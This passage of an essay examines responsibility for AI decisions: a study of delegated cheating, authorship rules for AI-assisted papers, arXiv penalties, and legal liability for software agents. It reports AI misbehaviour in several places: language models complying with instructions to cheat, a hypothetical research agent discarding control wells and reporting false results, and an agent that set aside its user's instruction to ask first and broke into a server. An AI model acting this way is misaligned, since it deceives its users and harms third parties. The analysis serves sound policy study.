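A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same rates among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The dial had seven settings, which gave people more ways to cheat a little, so the percentages aren't perfectly comparable. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people.

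The vagueness may matter more than whether the agent is a machine. In a later die-roll study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more often.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 42% of the human agents followed instructions to cheat fully, compared with 93% of the machine agents. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans often refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

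The machines were older language models, such as GPT-4, so the rates may differ for current ones. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness, especially when the researchers added the ban to the end of the participant's instructions. But someone has to anticipate each kind of cheating to forbid it, and a person who wants to cheat has no reason to add the ban.

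These findings show a weakness in approving limits in advance. If the wholesaler's finance director sets the agent the goal of keeping as much cash as possible, it may dispute valid invoices or pay them late without her ever having to say that she wants this. A specific rule to pay every valid invoice within 30 days, and an auditor who doesn't report to her, would protect suppliers better.

They also show that human involvement can help prevent deliberate wrongdoing, as well as catch errors. An employee whose boss tells her to cheat suppliers may refuse or report it. Replacing her with software that complies removes a person who might have prevented the cheating, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

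### Do people have a right to a human decision?

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people should get a human decision in some high-stakes cases, such as a judge's sentence or a doctor's choice of treatment, even if a machine would be more accurate. She relies on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. In her view, a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it would mean for that person's life and takes responsibility for making it. She thinks an AI system can't do this because it isn't self-aware and doesn't share human vulnerability. Her objection would therefore remain even if human experts agreed with every decision the system made.

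She also argues that delegating such decisions harms the people who used to make them. She thinks a society needs people who keep asking whether its laws are just, and a judge who has to sentence somebody in person may come to doubt that they are. If citizens hand over too many decisions, they may stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members.

One reply is that worse decisions also harm people. If doctors got 8% of 10,000 treatment decisions wrong and a machine got 5% wrong, insisting on doctors would mean 300 more wrong decisions. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever a machine is more accurate. It isn't obvious that a patient who dies because of a doctor's mistake was shown more respect than one whose treatment a machine chose correctly.

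Susienka doubts that AI systems are as fair as their supporters claim. Her example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. This is a good reason to demand evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't answer the reply, which is about cases where the machine really does better.

She also objects that a machine judges people by statistics about others, and writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far, because if a drug helped 80% of similar patients, the next patient has a good reason to take it, and a doctor would reason the same way. People can fairly demand that a decision take account of their own circumstances, but a machine may do this better or worse than a busy human.

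The argument from respect is more convincing for a criminal sentence than for a diagnosis. A diagnosis is mainly a claim about what is wrong with someone's body, so accuracy matters most. A sentence also expresses a community's condemnation, and it is reasonable to want a member of that community to deliver it and answer for it. Many medical decisions have both aspects. A machine could estimate an operation's chance of success, and a doctor could then help the patient decide whether that chance is worth the pain.

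Susienka considers a similar compromise, in which humans can override the machine, but doubts that they often would. She thinks psychological pressure and the demand for efficiency would push them to agree with it. She also argues that reporting a machine's conclusion is not the same as taking responsibility for it, which is true of a doctor who only reads out a recommendation. But a doctor who knows how often the system is wrong, has listened to the patient and is free to disagree can adopt its recommendation as her own judgement, much as she does with a laboratory result.

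Patients could also choose whether a human or a machine decides. A patient who cares more about survival than about who decides could ask for the machine's decision, and it would be odd to overrule her out of respect for her. But her choice would not address Susienka's worry about society, because doctors and judges would still lose practice if most people chose the machine.

A human who approves hundreds of decisions a day at 30 seconds each is likely to miss many of the machine's errors, and has no time to consider what each decision means for the person concerned. A court or hospital that promises a human decision therefore has to employ enough people to make it properly.

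## Who answers for a scientific finding made with AI?

Readers expect a person to answer for a scientific paper, even if AI made some of the decisions behind it, and they check the author list to see who that is. Journals keep AI systems off that list, even when a system proposed the idea, ran the experiment and wrote the first draft.

### What an author vouches for

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires authors to meet all four of its conditions.

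| Condition | Could an AI system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Contributing substantially to the idea or design, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes. Robin chose drugs to test, and Adam ran its own experiments |
| Drafting the paper or critically reviewing its content | Yes. Language models can draft whole papers |
| Approving the final version | It can state its approval, but a user can usually get it to state the opposite |
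| Agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation | No, according to the ICMJE |

Authors take credit for the work and promise to answer for it. Raising the money or supervising the group is not enough to make someone an author. Each author should know which co-author is responsible for each part.

The ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". People who use AI must say how they used it and answer for the result. In January, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce and also requires reviewers and editors to disclose their use of AI.

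The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences because they are not legal entities (COPE, 2023). The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's position (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*), and King reports that publishers generally exclude AI systems on similar grounds.

COPE's legal reasons are the weaker ones. A company is a legal entity and can own copyright, but the ICMJE doesn't accept a group's name alone in place of authors and asks which members take responsibility. Making AI systems legal persons would therefore not make them suitable authors.

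The ICMJE's reason is stronger, although the committee states it without arguing for it. When a journal receives a complaint, it needs someone who can find the original samples and whose employer will investigate if she refuses. Journals do list researchers who died before publication, but those researchers could have answered for their work while they were alive, and their co-authors still can.

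### Can one author of thousands answer for a paper?

In 2015, two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. None of them could have explained every part of the detectors, the software and the statistics, so the paper would have no authors if authorship required that.

The philosopher John Hardwig raised this problem in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a physics paper with 99 authors. Some of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. He argued that a scientist can have good reason to believe a result without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that a colleague has that evidence. Trusting the colleague would often be more rational than checking everything herself, because she would do it worse. Hardwig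 concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

An author can meet the ICMJE's fourth condition without being able to answer every question about the work herself, because it requires her to make sure that questions are investigated. A physicist who built part of a detector can pass a question about the statistics to the right colleague and insist on a reply. The committee asks more of large groups, whose members should have "full confidence" in the accuracy of one another's work. In a group of 5,000 people, that can only mean confidence in the collaboration's procedures and in colleagues most of them have never met.

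This is a problem for the argument against AI authors, because an AI agent with a list of who did what could also pass on a question and chase the reply, perhaps more reliably than a busy professor. If accountability required only that, the agent would qualify. The physicist differs because she has made a commitment that others can enforce. If she buries a serious complaint, she may lose her reputation or her job. So the case against AI authors depends much more on what happens to an author who fails in her duty than on how well she understands the paper.

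A scientist can therefore be a paper's author without understanding every step an AI system took, just as she need not understand every step her colleagues took, but she needs a good reason to rely on the system. Hardwig later stressed that trust in a colleague depends on the colleague's honesty as well as competence. With an AI system, a scientist has to rely on measured error rates and records of what it did.

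Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg are less confident about large collaborations. They argue that research spread over many sites involves local decisions that depend on people's values and interests. Suppose 50 clinics test a drug, and each doctor decides when to repeat a borderline reading. A doctor who fears missing a useful drug may repeat disappointing readings more often than good ones. By the time the results reach the lead author, nobody can reconstruct these choices, so she can't defend them even if she knows every colleague's name.

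As a remedy, they propose modelling the collaboration itself, describing who made which kinds of decision and what interests might have influenced them. AI could make such a model easier to build, since software can log every reading it repeats. It could also leave more decisions hidden, because an agent may make thousands of small choices that nobody thought of as choices.

### A conference with AI authors

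Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule on authorship. It asked for papers in which an AI system had done most of the work, and required that system to be listed as the first author. People could join as co-authors to advise and support it. AI systems wrote the initial reviews, and human experts assessed the most promising papers. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions.

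Every paper had to include a checklist estimating how much of the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing came from AI. The checklist is more informative than an ordinary author list, which doesn't distinguish a person who had the main idea from one who supplied samples. The conference showed that an author list can record a machine's contribution, but an AI system can't agree to a conference's terms, and the conference gave it no duty that anyone could enforce. People submitted the papers, and a reader who found an invented reference would have had to take it up with them.

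King suggests keeping AI systems off the author list but giving each one a permanent identity that other papers can cite, along with a statement of what it contributed. Humans would act as guarantors for the paper. He thinks a system deserves substantive credit if it produced the essential hypothesis or the decisive experiment, and the discovery probably would not have happened without it. His proposal seems better than giving "author" a second meaning, because readers would still know that every author had promised to answer for the work.

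### Penalties for unchecked text

That promise has little effect if nothing happens to authors who break it. In May 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

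arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence". According to CERN Courier (2026), examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Such mistakes show that nobody read the text properly, and a moderator can recognise them without being an expert in the subject. The ban therefore punishes a failure to check, and most scientific errors would not trigger it. The misread X-ray patterns behind the A-Lab's correction, for instance, would not have led to a ban.

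Dietterich's rule may be harsh on large groups of authors. If one of 200 authors adds an invented reference the night before submission, the other 199 are also fully responsible for it. The rule gives authors a reason to agree on who checks the references, but banning all 200 would punish many who could not have prevented the mistake.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that one researcher took 54 seconds to fake a paper about an experiment he had never performed. The ban mostly catches careless people, because a careful cheat can remove the obvious signs of AI use.

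arXiv has since limited the number of papers as well. Submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up, Gault (2026) reports. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two papers a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which cites *Nature*. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. The limit is crude, since it affects good and bad papers alike, but it stops output from growing much faster than the number of people willing to put their names to it. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that it has sharpened the debate about protecting the scientific literature.

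Conferences and journals can also penalise authors. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, told authors before its 2026 meeting that they had to disclose their use of language models and were responsible for any false statements the models generated. It warned that it could reject papers without review if they broke these rules. According to Library Learning Space (2025), COPE's 2025 guidelines advise journals to retract a paper if they can't verify who wrote it, if accountability is uncertain, or if the authors hid their use of AI. A journal could therefore retract a paper even if its findings are true.

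Journals' disclosure policies have so far done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing, according to analyses cited in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that invented citations have appeared in papers accepted at leading venues. One problem is that authors may fear that reviewers will mark them down for disclosing AI use, while those who hide it are rarely caught. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is consulting on a global standard for these disclosures, which would at least make clear what authors should report.

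A disclosure also doesn't show that anyone could check the work. Physicists and other researchers who discussed AI in *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) agreed that scientists must "retain the capacity to verify results". They also held software developers accountable for fully documenting their programs, since scientists can't allow for faults they don't know about.

### A responsibility map for a small laboratory

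King's responsibility map extends this idea to everyone involved. The institution should name who authorises experiments, monitors the work, verifies conclusions, investigates failures, reports incidents and can suspend the system. The more autonomous the system is, and the harder its actions are to reverse, the clearer the map has to be.

Suppose a university group of five people is looking for an enzyme that breaks down a weedkiller. A doctoral student gives the task to an AI agent. The agent searches a gene database, chooses 40 enzymes, orders tests from a commercial robotic laboratory, analyses the results and drafts a paper. The group's map might look like this:

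| Party | What it controls | What it must check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | How the agent analyses data and what it records | That the manual lists known faults, and that the log includes every reading the agent discards |
| Tool provider, which runs the gene database | The database entries | That entries match their sources, and that users hear about corrections |
| Laboratory operator | The robots and instruments | That the instruments are calibrated and each well contains what the group ordered |
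| User, the doctoral student | The agent's instructions and daily work | The discarded readings, the references, and whether the draft goes beyond the data |
| Principal investigator, who leads the group | The question, the rules for discarding data, and the decision to publish | That a second method confirms the main result, and that the student has the time and training to do her part |
| Institution | Permission, training and the stored logs | That someone competent can stop the work, and that someone independent investigates complaints |
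| Publisher | Peer review and corrections | That every author has accepted responsibility, and that reviewers can see the log |

In answer to King's other questions, the student could monitor the agent, and she or the operator could suspend it. The principal investigator would authorise experiments, verify the conclusions and report incidents to the university.

The map becomes useful when something goes wrong. The robotic laboratory measures how much weedkiller is left after a day. It also fills ten comparison wells with weedkiller but no enzyme. The weedkiller level falls by half in these wells too, because it sticks to the plastic. The agent treats the ten wells as faulty and discards them, then reports that 31 enzymes work, although none of them does.

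The operator filled the wells correctly and the database was accurate, so neither is at fault on these facts. The student had a duty to look at the discarded readings, which would have shown that all ten comparison wells were missing. The principal investigator should have confirmed the result with a second method, such as testing for the substances the weedkiller breaks down into. If the developer knew that its agent tended to discard surprising comparison wells and left this out of the manual, it shares the responsibility. If the principal investigator had demanded a finished paper by the next morning, much of the student's share would pass to him.

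The map is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because each person knows beforehand which part she is responsible for. But the student's name on it would mean little if she had no time or authority to check.

The map's weakness is that a small group can't impose duties on a large developer. The group can write that the developer must list known faults, but the developer may promise nothing in the licence. The university should therefore include only duties that each party has accepted in writing or that the law imposes on it. It should assign the remaining checks to its own staff, or not use the system for work that depends on those checks.

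### Does research liability carry over?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that existing arrangements for liability will mostly be enough. Institutions already answer for their employees' negligence, manufacturers answer for defective products, and many research projects involve several institutions with different duties. AI agents would work under supervision inside these institutions, so questions of liability would "map naturally onto current practice". The main requirement is a record of which human or AI system did what, and why. If an agent orders the wrong procedure and a machine breaks, investigators could use the record to find out whether the fault was in the plan or its execution.

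Mo argues that attribution fails when agents do the research. Scientists accept a colleague's explanation partly because she would lose credibility if it were false, others can question her, and her institution can punish misconduct. Earlier changes to science, such as peer review and papers with thousands of authors, kept these safeguards. An agent has no career to lose, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. When somebody finds an error, the people involved may not understand the decisions that led to it, so nobody has enough responsibility to correct it.

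Both sides want detailed logs, and they disagree less than it seems because they are mostly concerned with different failures. Tomašev and colleagues discuss damage that someone has to pay for, such as a broken instrument, and a university can pay whether a student or an agent gave the instruction. Mo is concerned with false findings. People rarely sue over these, and science relies on authors' reputations to discourage them. A university's liability for equipment doesn't make an agent's explanation more trustworthy.

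Mo proposes naming a person responsible for verifying each contribution by an AI system. In the weedkiller project, the student would answer for the agent's analysis and another member of the group for its search of the database. Someone would then again have something to lose, provided the group has enough people to do the checking. Mo estimates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years, assuming that agents' abilities double every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays constant.

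The estimate is shaky because the doubling times measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and an agent that completes tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many findings. People can also check findings faster with better tools. But Tomašev and colleagues accept the underlying worry. They say more AI research will need more human experts to review it, and they leave open whether existing arrangements can handle the volume. Their optimism depends on real supervision of agents, which Mo expects to fail. Tomašev and colleagues all work at Google DeepMind, which builds such agents and would benefit if regulators agreed that little needs to change.

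### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Credit for a finding and accountability for it can belong to different people. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its AI model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

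If the group is right, it deserves much of the credit, even if Claude added something important. Anthropic, not the group, has to answer for its own announcement, including whatever it said about Claude's part in the discovery. Claude can't take over this duty, and its own account would be poor evidence of where the idea came from.

Testing the enzymes would not settle the dispute either, because even if they work exactly as Anthropic says, the Copenhagen group might have found them first. The ICMJE makes humans responsible for proper attribution when they use AI, but a search of the literature can't find unpublished work. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a similar problem with another celebrated AI result, which rederived a mechanism that a human laboratory had established but not yet published.

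The ICMJE's rules would also make sharing the credit awkward. If the group's findings were a substantial contribution to a paper by Anthropic, the group should have had the chance to help write and approve it. As authors, its members would have been accountable for the whole paper, including analyses by Claude that they had never seen. They might reasonably have preferred a citation or an acknowledgement, which would have credited their four years of work without making them vouch for Anthropic's work.

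King wants AI systems to save the prompts, the information they retrieved and their intermediate hypotheses, so that investigators can trace where an idea came from. Such a record could show whether the Copenhagen group's findings reached Claude before it proposed the enzyme system. Anthropic would probably hold most of the record, so an independent investigator would need access to it. The investigator would also need the Copenhagen group's permission to read its unpublished work.

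## Who is liable when a software agent causes harm?

People rarely sue over a false scientific finding, but they often want compensation when software damages their computers or exposes their private data. A court can't collect money from the software, so the people harmed need legal grounds for making a person or company pay.

More than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff discussed the possible reasons in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Their main example is the agent that broke into a server to book a class, and the paper adds details that would matter in court. The user, Alice, had told the agent to ask her before it bought anything, opened sensitive data or took any other major step. The company that sold her the agent had built it on another developer's model. The seller's terms warned that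 the agent might act unexpectedly and made users responsible for what it did. The server belonged to a cloud company that had industry-standard security and lost money when the break-in caused more downtime. Identity thieves then used the leaked data to steal from some of the strangers it belonged to.

| Legal route | Why someone has to pay | Main difficulty in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They were careless towards someone they had a duty to protect | Proving who was careless and that this caused the losses |
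| Liability for those who act on one's behalf | Someone working for them did wrong | The agent isn't a legal person, and nobody asked it to break in |
| Product liability | They made or supplied a defective product | The law may not cover leaked data |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | They carried on the activity, however carefully | Lawyers disagree about whether AI agents are dangerous enough |

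### Negligence

A claimant first has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. In Singapore this requires foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the two, and a court can still refuse to recognise a duty on policy grounds. The group generally agreed that carelessness by the companies could foreseeably harm the cloud company and the strangers. A close enough relationship was harder to establish, because the company that sold the agent had no dealings with any of these victims, and if it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everyone.

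One reply in the paper is that such companies sell their products for large-scale use, and people already expect them to repair security flaws. Drivers also owe a duty to strangers, so a large number of possible victims doesn't by itself rule out a duty. But a driver's duty covers people near the road, and it is hard to draw a similar boundary for an agent that can reach any website.

The next step is to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care. IMDA's group looked at what each party controlled:

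- The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could tell its customers about remaining weaknesses.
- The company that sold the agent could test it for the same faults and add a way for users to approve its actions.
- The supplier of the browser tool could perhaps have blocked websites known to be harmful, but its tool had worked correctly.
- Alice could give careful instructions and watch what the agent did.

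The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". By that standard she did well, because she had told the agent to ask first. Expecting her to stay up until midnight to watch it would defeat the purpose of having it.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a US Senate hearing in September that agents often do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court would have to decide how much automatic monitoring is reasonable, with little established practice to guide it.

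Causation is harder to prove. The agent's reasoning record suggests that the agent recognised Alice's instruction and set it aside. That helps Alice, because a better instruction would probably have made no difference. But such records don't always reflect what produced an action, so a court can't simply accept them.

Third parties who were harmed would need to show that a particular failing, perhaps in the model's training or the agent's design, caused the harm. The evidence is in code, logs and training data that the companies may regard as trade secrets. Even with full access, an expert might be unable to say how many training examples would have been enough. Some members of the group thought courts could handle this as they have handled other complicated evidence, while others thought AI was uniquely difficult.

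The last difficulty is foreseeability, which also limits the losses a victim can recover. The law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not how it happened. In the paper's example, a company uses a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial losses.

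This rule resembles the broader view of responsibility for the laboratory fire and has the same weakness, because the answer depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Almost any software can cause "financial loss", but "identity theft after a break-in" is a much less obvious risk of a booking assistant, and the group thought a court might regard the hack as an abnormal escalation. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who releases or uses one accepts that risk. But then every harm would be foreseeable, and the requirement would no longer limit liability. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face made break-ins by agents easier to foresee.

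But every party might have taken reasonable care, and then the cloud company and the strangers would recover nothing through negligence. Most of the group still thought existing law could deal with many cases and the practical difficulty of proving a claim was the larger problem. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could face such claims, although the paper says its views are not those of the members' institutions.

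### Is the agent an employee or a tool?

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong, as with the bakery and its driver. The Singapore group briefly considered whether similar rules could make a company liable for an AI agent, but set the idea aside to focus on contract and negligence.

In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The law firm Dickinson Wright therefore concludes in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that a company can't blame its software for acting on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost.

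But people aren't liable for everything their tools do. If a driver's brakes fail despite proper maintenance, she is usually not negligent. Calling the agent a tool means it can't be a defendant, but doesn't settle whether Alice or one of the companies has to pay. It also isn't obvious who was using the tool, since Alice gave the instruction but the company that sold the agent may have been running it on its own computers.

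A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led one trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to undo the trades, arguing that the seller had known they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge asked instead whether a reasonable trader who saw the result would have recognised an error.

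The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do. The test fits Alice's agent badly, because the programmer may never have considered that the agent might break into a server to book a class. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem, but it makes deals less certain, because a court could later decide that a surprising price was unreasonable.

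### Europe's new rules on defective products

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), victims do not have to prove carelessness. The directive defines software as a product. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Older accounts, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the date as 9 December.

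A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

In Alice's case, the company that sold the agent would count as its manufacturer. The model's developer could also be liable if its model was a component that made the agent defective. If both were liable, a victim could demand full compensation from either, and whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other.

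The directive also addresses evidence that companies keep secret. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

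These rules would help the strangers a lot if the directive covered their losses. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't list data leaks or money lost to identity thieves. On this wording, someone who became ill with anxiety after the leak might have a claim, but someone who only lost money probably would not. If the agent had wiped the strangers' family photographs, their claim would be much stronger. The cloud company couldn't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim for their own damage.

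Companies can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for an agent's tendency to break into servers. But a defect can be discoverable even if nobody could have predicted the particular break-in, just as a tester can find a weak brake without knowing where the car will crash.

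The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It contained common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The European Commission withdrew it on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+. The strangers in Alice's case would therefore have to rely on national rules of evidence if they sued for carelessness. They could also use data-protection law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves unchanged.

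### Paying without fault

Strict liability could go further and make a company pay for harm even if nobody finds a defect. The Singapore group discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868 in which water burst out of a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from the case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land can be liable if it escapes, however careful he was. Some members found this a useful comparison for an agent that strays from its intended task. Others were wary of calling AI agents dangerous, as the rule would generally require.

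A law could make the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the business that uses it jointly liable. Victims could claim from any of them, or the law could name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others later. Either way, victims would be paid without first having to find out what went wrong inside the agent. The companies would still have to work that out among themselves, but they have the logs and experts to do it.

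One objection in IMDA's paper, repeated in The Business Times, is that careful and careless companies would be equally liable, so companies would have less reason to test their products. This seems wrong in simple cases. Suppose an agent would cause $10 million of harm a year, and $1 million of testing would cut this to $4 million. A company that must pay for all the harm saves $5 million by testing. The objection is stronger if companies split the cost equally however careful they were, or if a company would go bankrupt long before paying in full.

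Users present a more serious problem, because Alice might give an agent more access than it needs if somebody else pays for every mistake. The law could reduce her compensation when her own carelessness contributed to her loss, but that wouldn't make her more careful with strangers' data.

Companies may also avoid useful markets if they can't estimate what they might owe. The group therefore considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount owed, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A cap would make insurance easier to price, but it would leave some victims of the largest accidents without full compensation.

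### Human oversight and the excuse of autonomy

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm before anyone has to claim compensation. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law making this change had entered into force.

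An assistant that books classes would probably not count as high-risk, and Alice would have no oversight duties anyway, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. For high-risk systems, the delay could also affect compensation. The Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Victims can't use a breach of the oversight duties to establish that presumption until those duties apply.

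California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of her case, and defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, couldn't have foreseen the harm, or didn't cause it. The company that sold Alice's agent could therefore argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, but not that the agent acted on its own.

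### The American bill on hacking by agents

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright. Its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000. But it is hard to argue that a company intended the access if it did not know its agent was breaking into a server.

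On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would partly replace this intent requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know their agent could hack but did not build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

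MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes the principle Hawley uses to promote the bill, "if you break it, you pay for it". That would be strict liability, but the bill as reported would not hold a developer liable if it had used reasonable safeguards. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, as they do in negligence cases. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, comes closer to his principle. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

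The AI Agent Accountability Act was still a bill on 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The Senate hearing he chaired the day before the announcement ended without agreement on next steps.

### What contracts can and cannot do

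Companies can use contracts to settle much of who pays when an agent causes harm, without waiting for new laws. Suppose a hotel uses a developer's agent to handle bookings, and the agent publishes guests' passport details. Under the contract, the developer might owe the hotel nothing for the agent's mistakes. The contract might also include an indemnity, a promise by the hotel to repay the developer for any claims by outsiders. If the guests won €200,000 from the developer, the hotel would have to reimburse the developer.

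Large developers can often insist on such terms. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. A business that accepts these terms takes on the risk of faults in a model it cannot inspect or retrain. It may pass the risk on to its own customers, as the company in Alice's case did.

Contracts can also divide risk sensibly. In one of IMDA's examples, a company lets an agent buy goods and has staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff can still undo a mistake they find in the review. But this takes some bargaining power, which Alice doesn't have. The group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, consumers will bear all the risk. Singapore, like some other countries, limits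 what companies can disclaim.

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. The hotel's guests never agreed to the developer's terms, so the terms can't simply cancel their claims. For the same reason, the guests usually can't enforce promises in the contract. If the developer had promised the hotel that its agent would never publish personal data, only the hotel could sue over that broken promise.

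The indemnity still affects who bears the loss. If the hotel goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay the guests and can't recover the money, so it has some reason to care whether its customers can pay. The Product Liability Directive protects injured people more directly, since a company can't use a contract to limit its liability to them. Companies remain largely free to divide the cost among themselves.

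### Hilbert's five layers of choice

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, proposes a common method for deciding such cases in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* explains that he divides the life of an AI system into five layers of human choice. Applied to Alice's agent, they might look like this:

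| Layer | What people choose | What a court might ask about Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should aim for | Did the developer reward finishing a task more than respecting limits? |
| Training and alignment | The data, the design and the feedback that shape its behaviour | Did training teach the model to stop when it could not reach the user? |
| Deployment | The users, permissions and safeguards | Why could the agent act on a major step without Alice's approval? |
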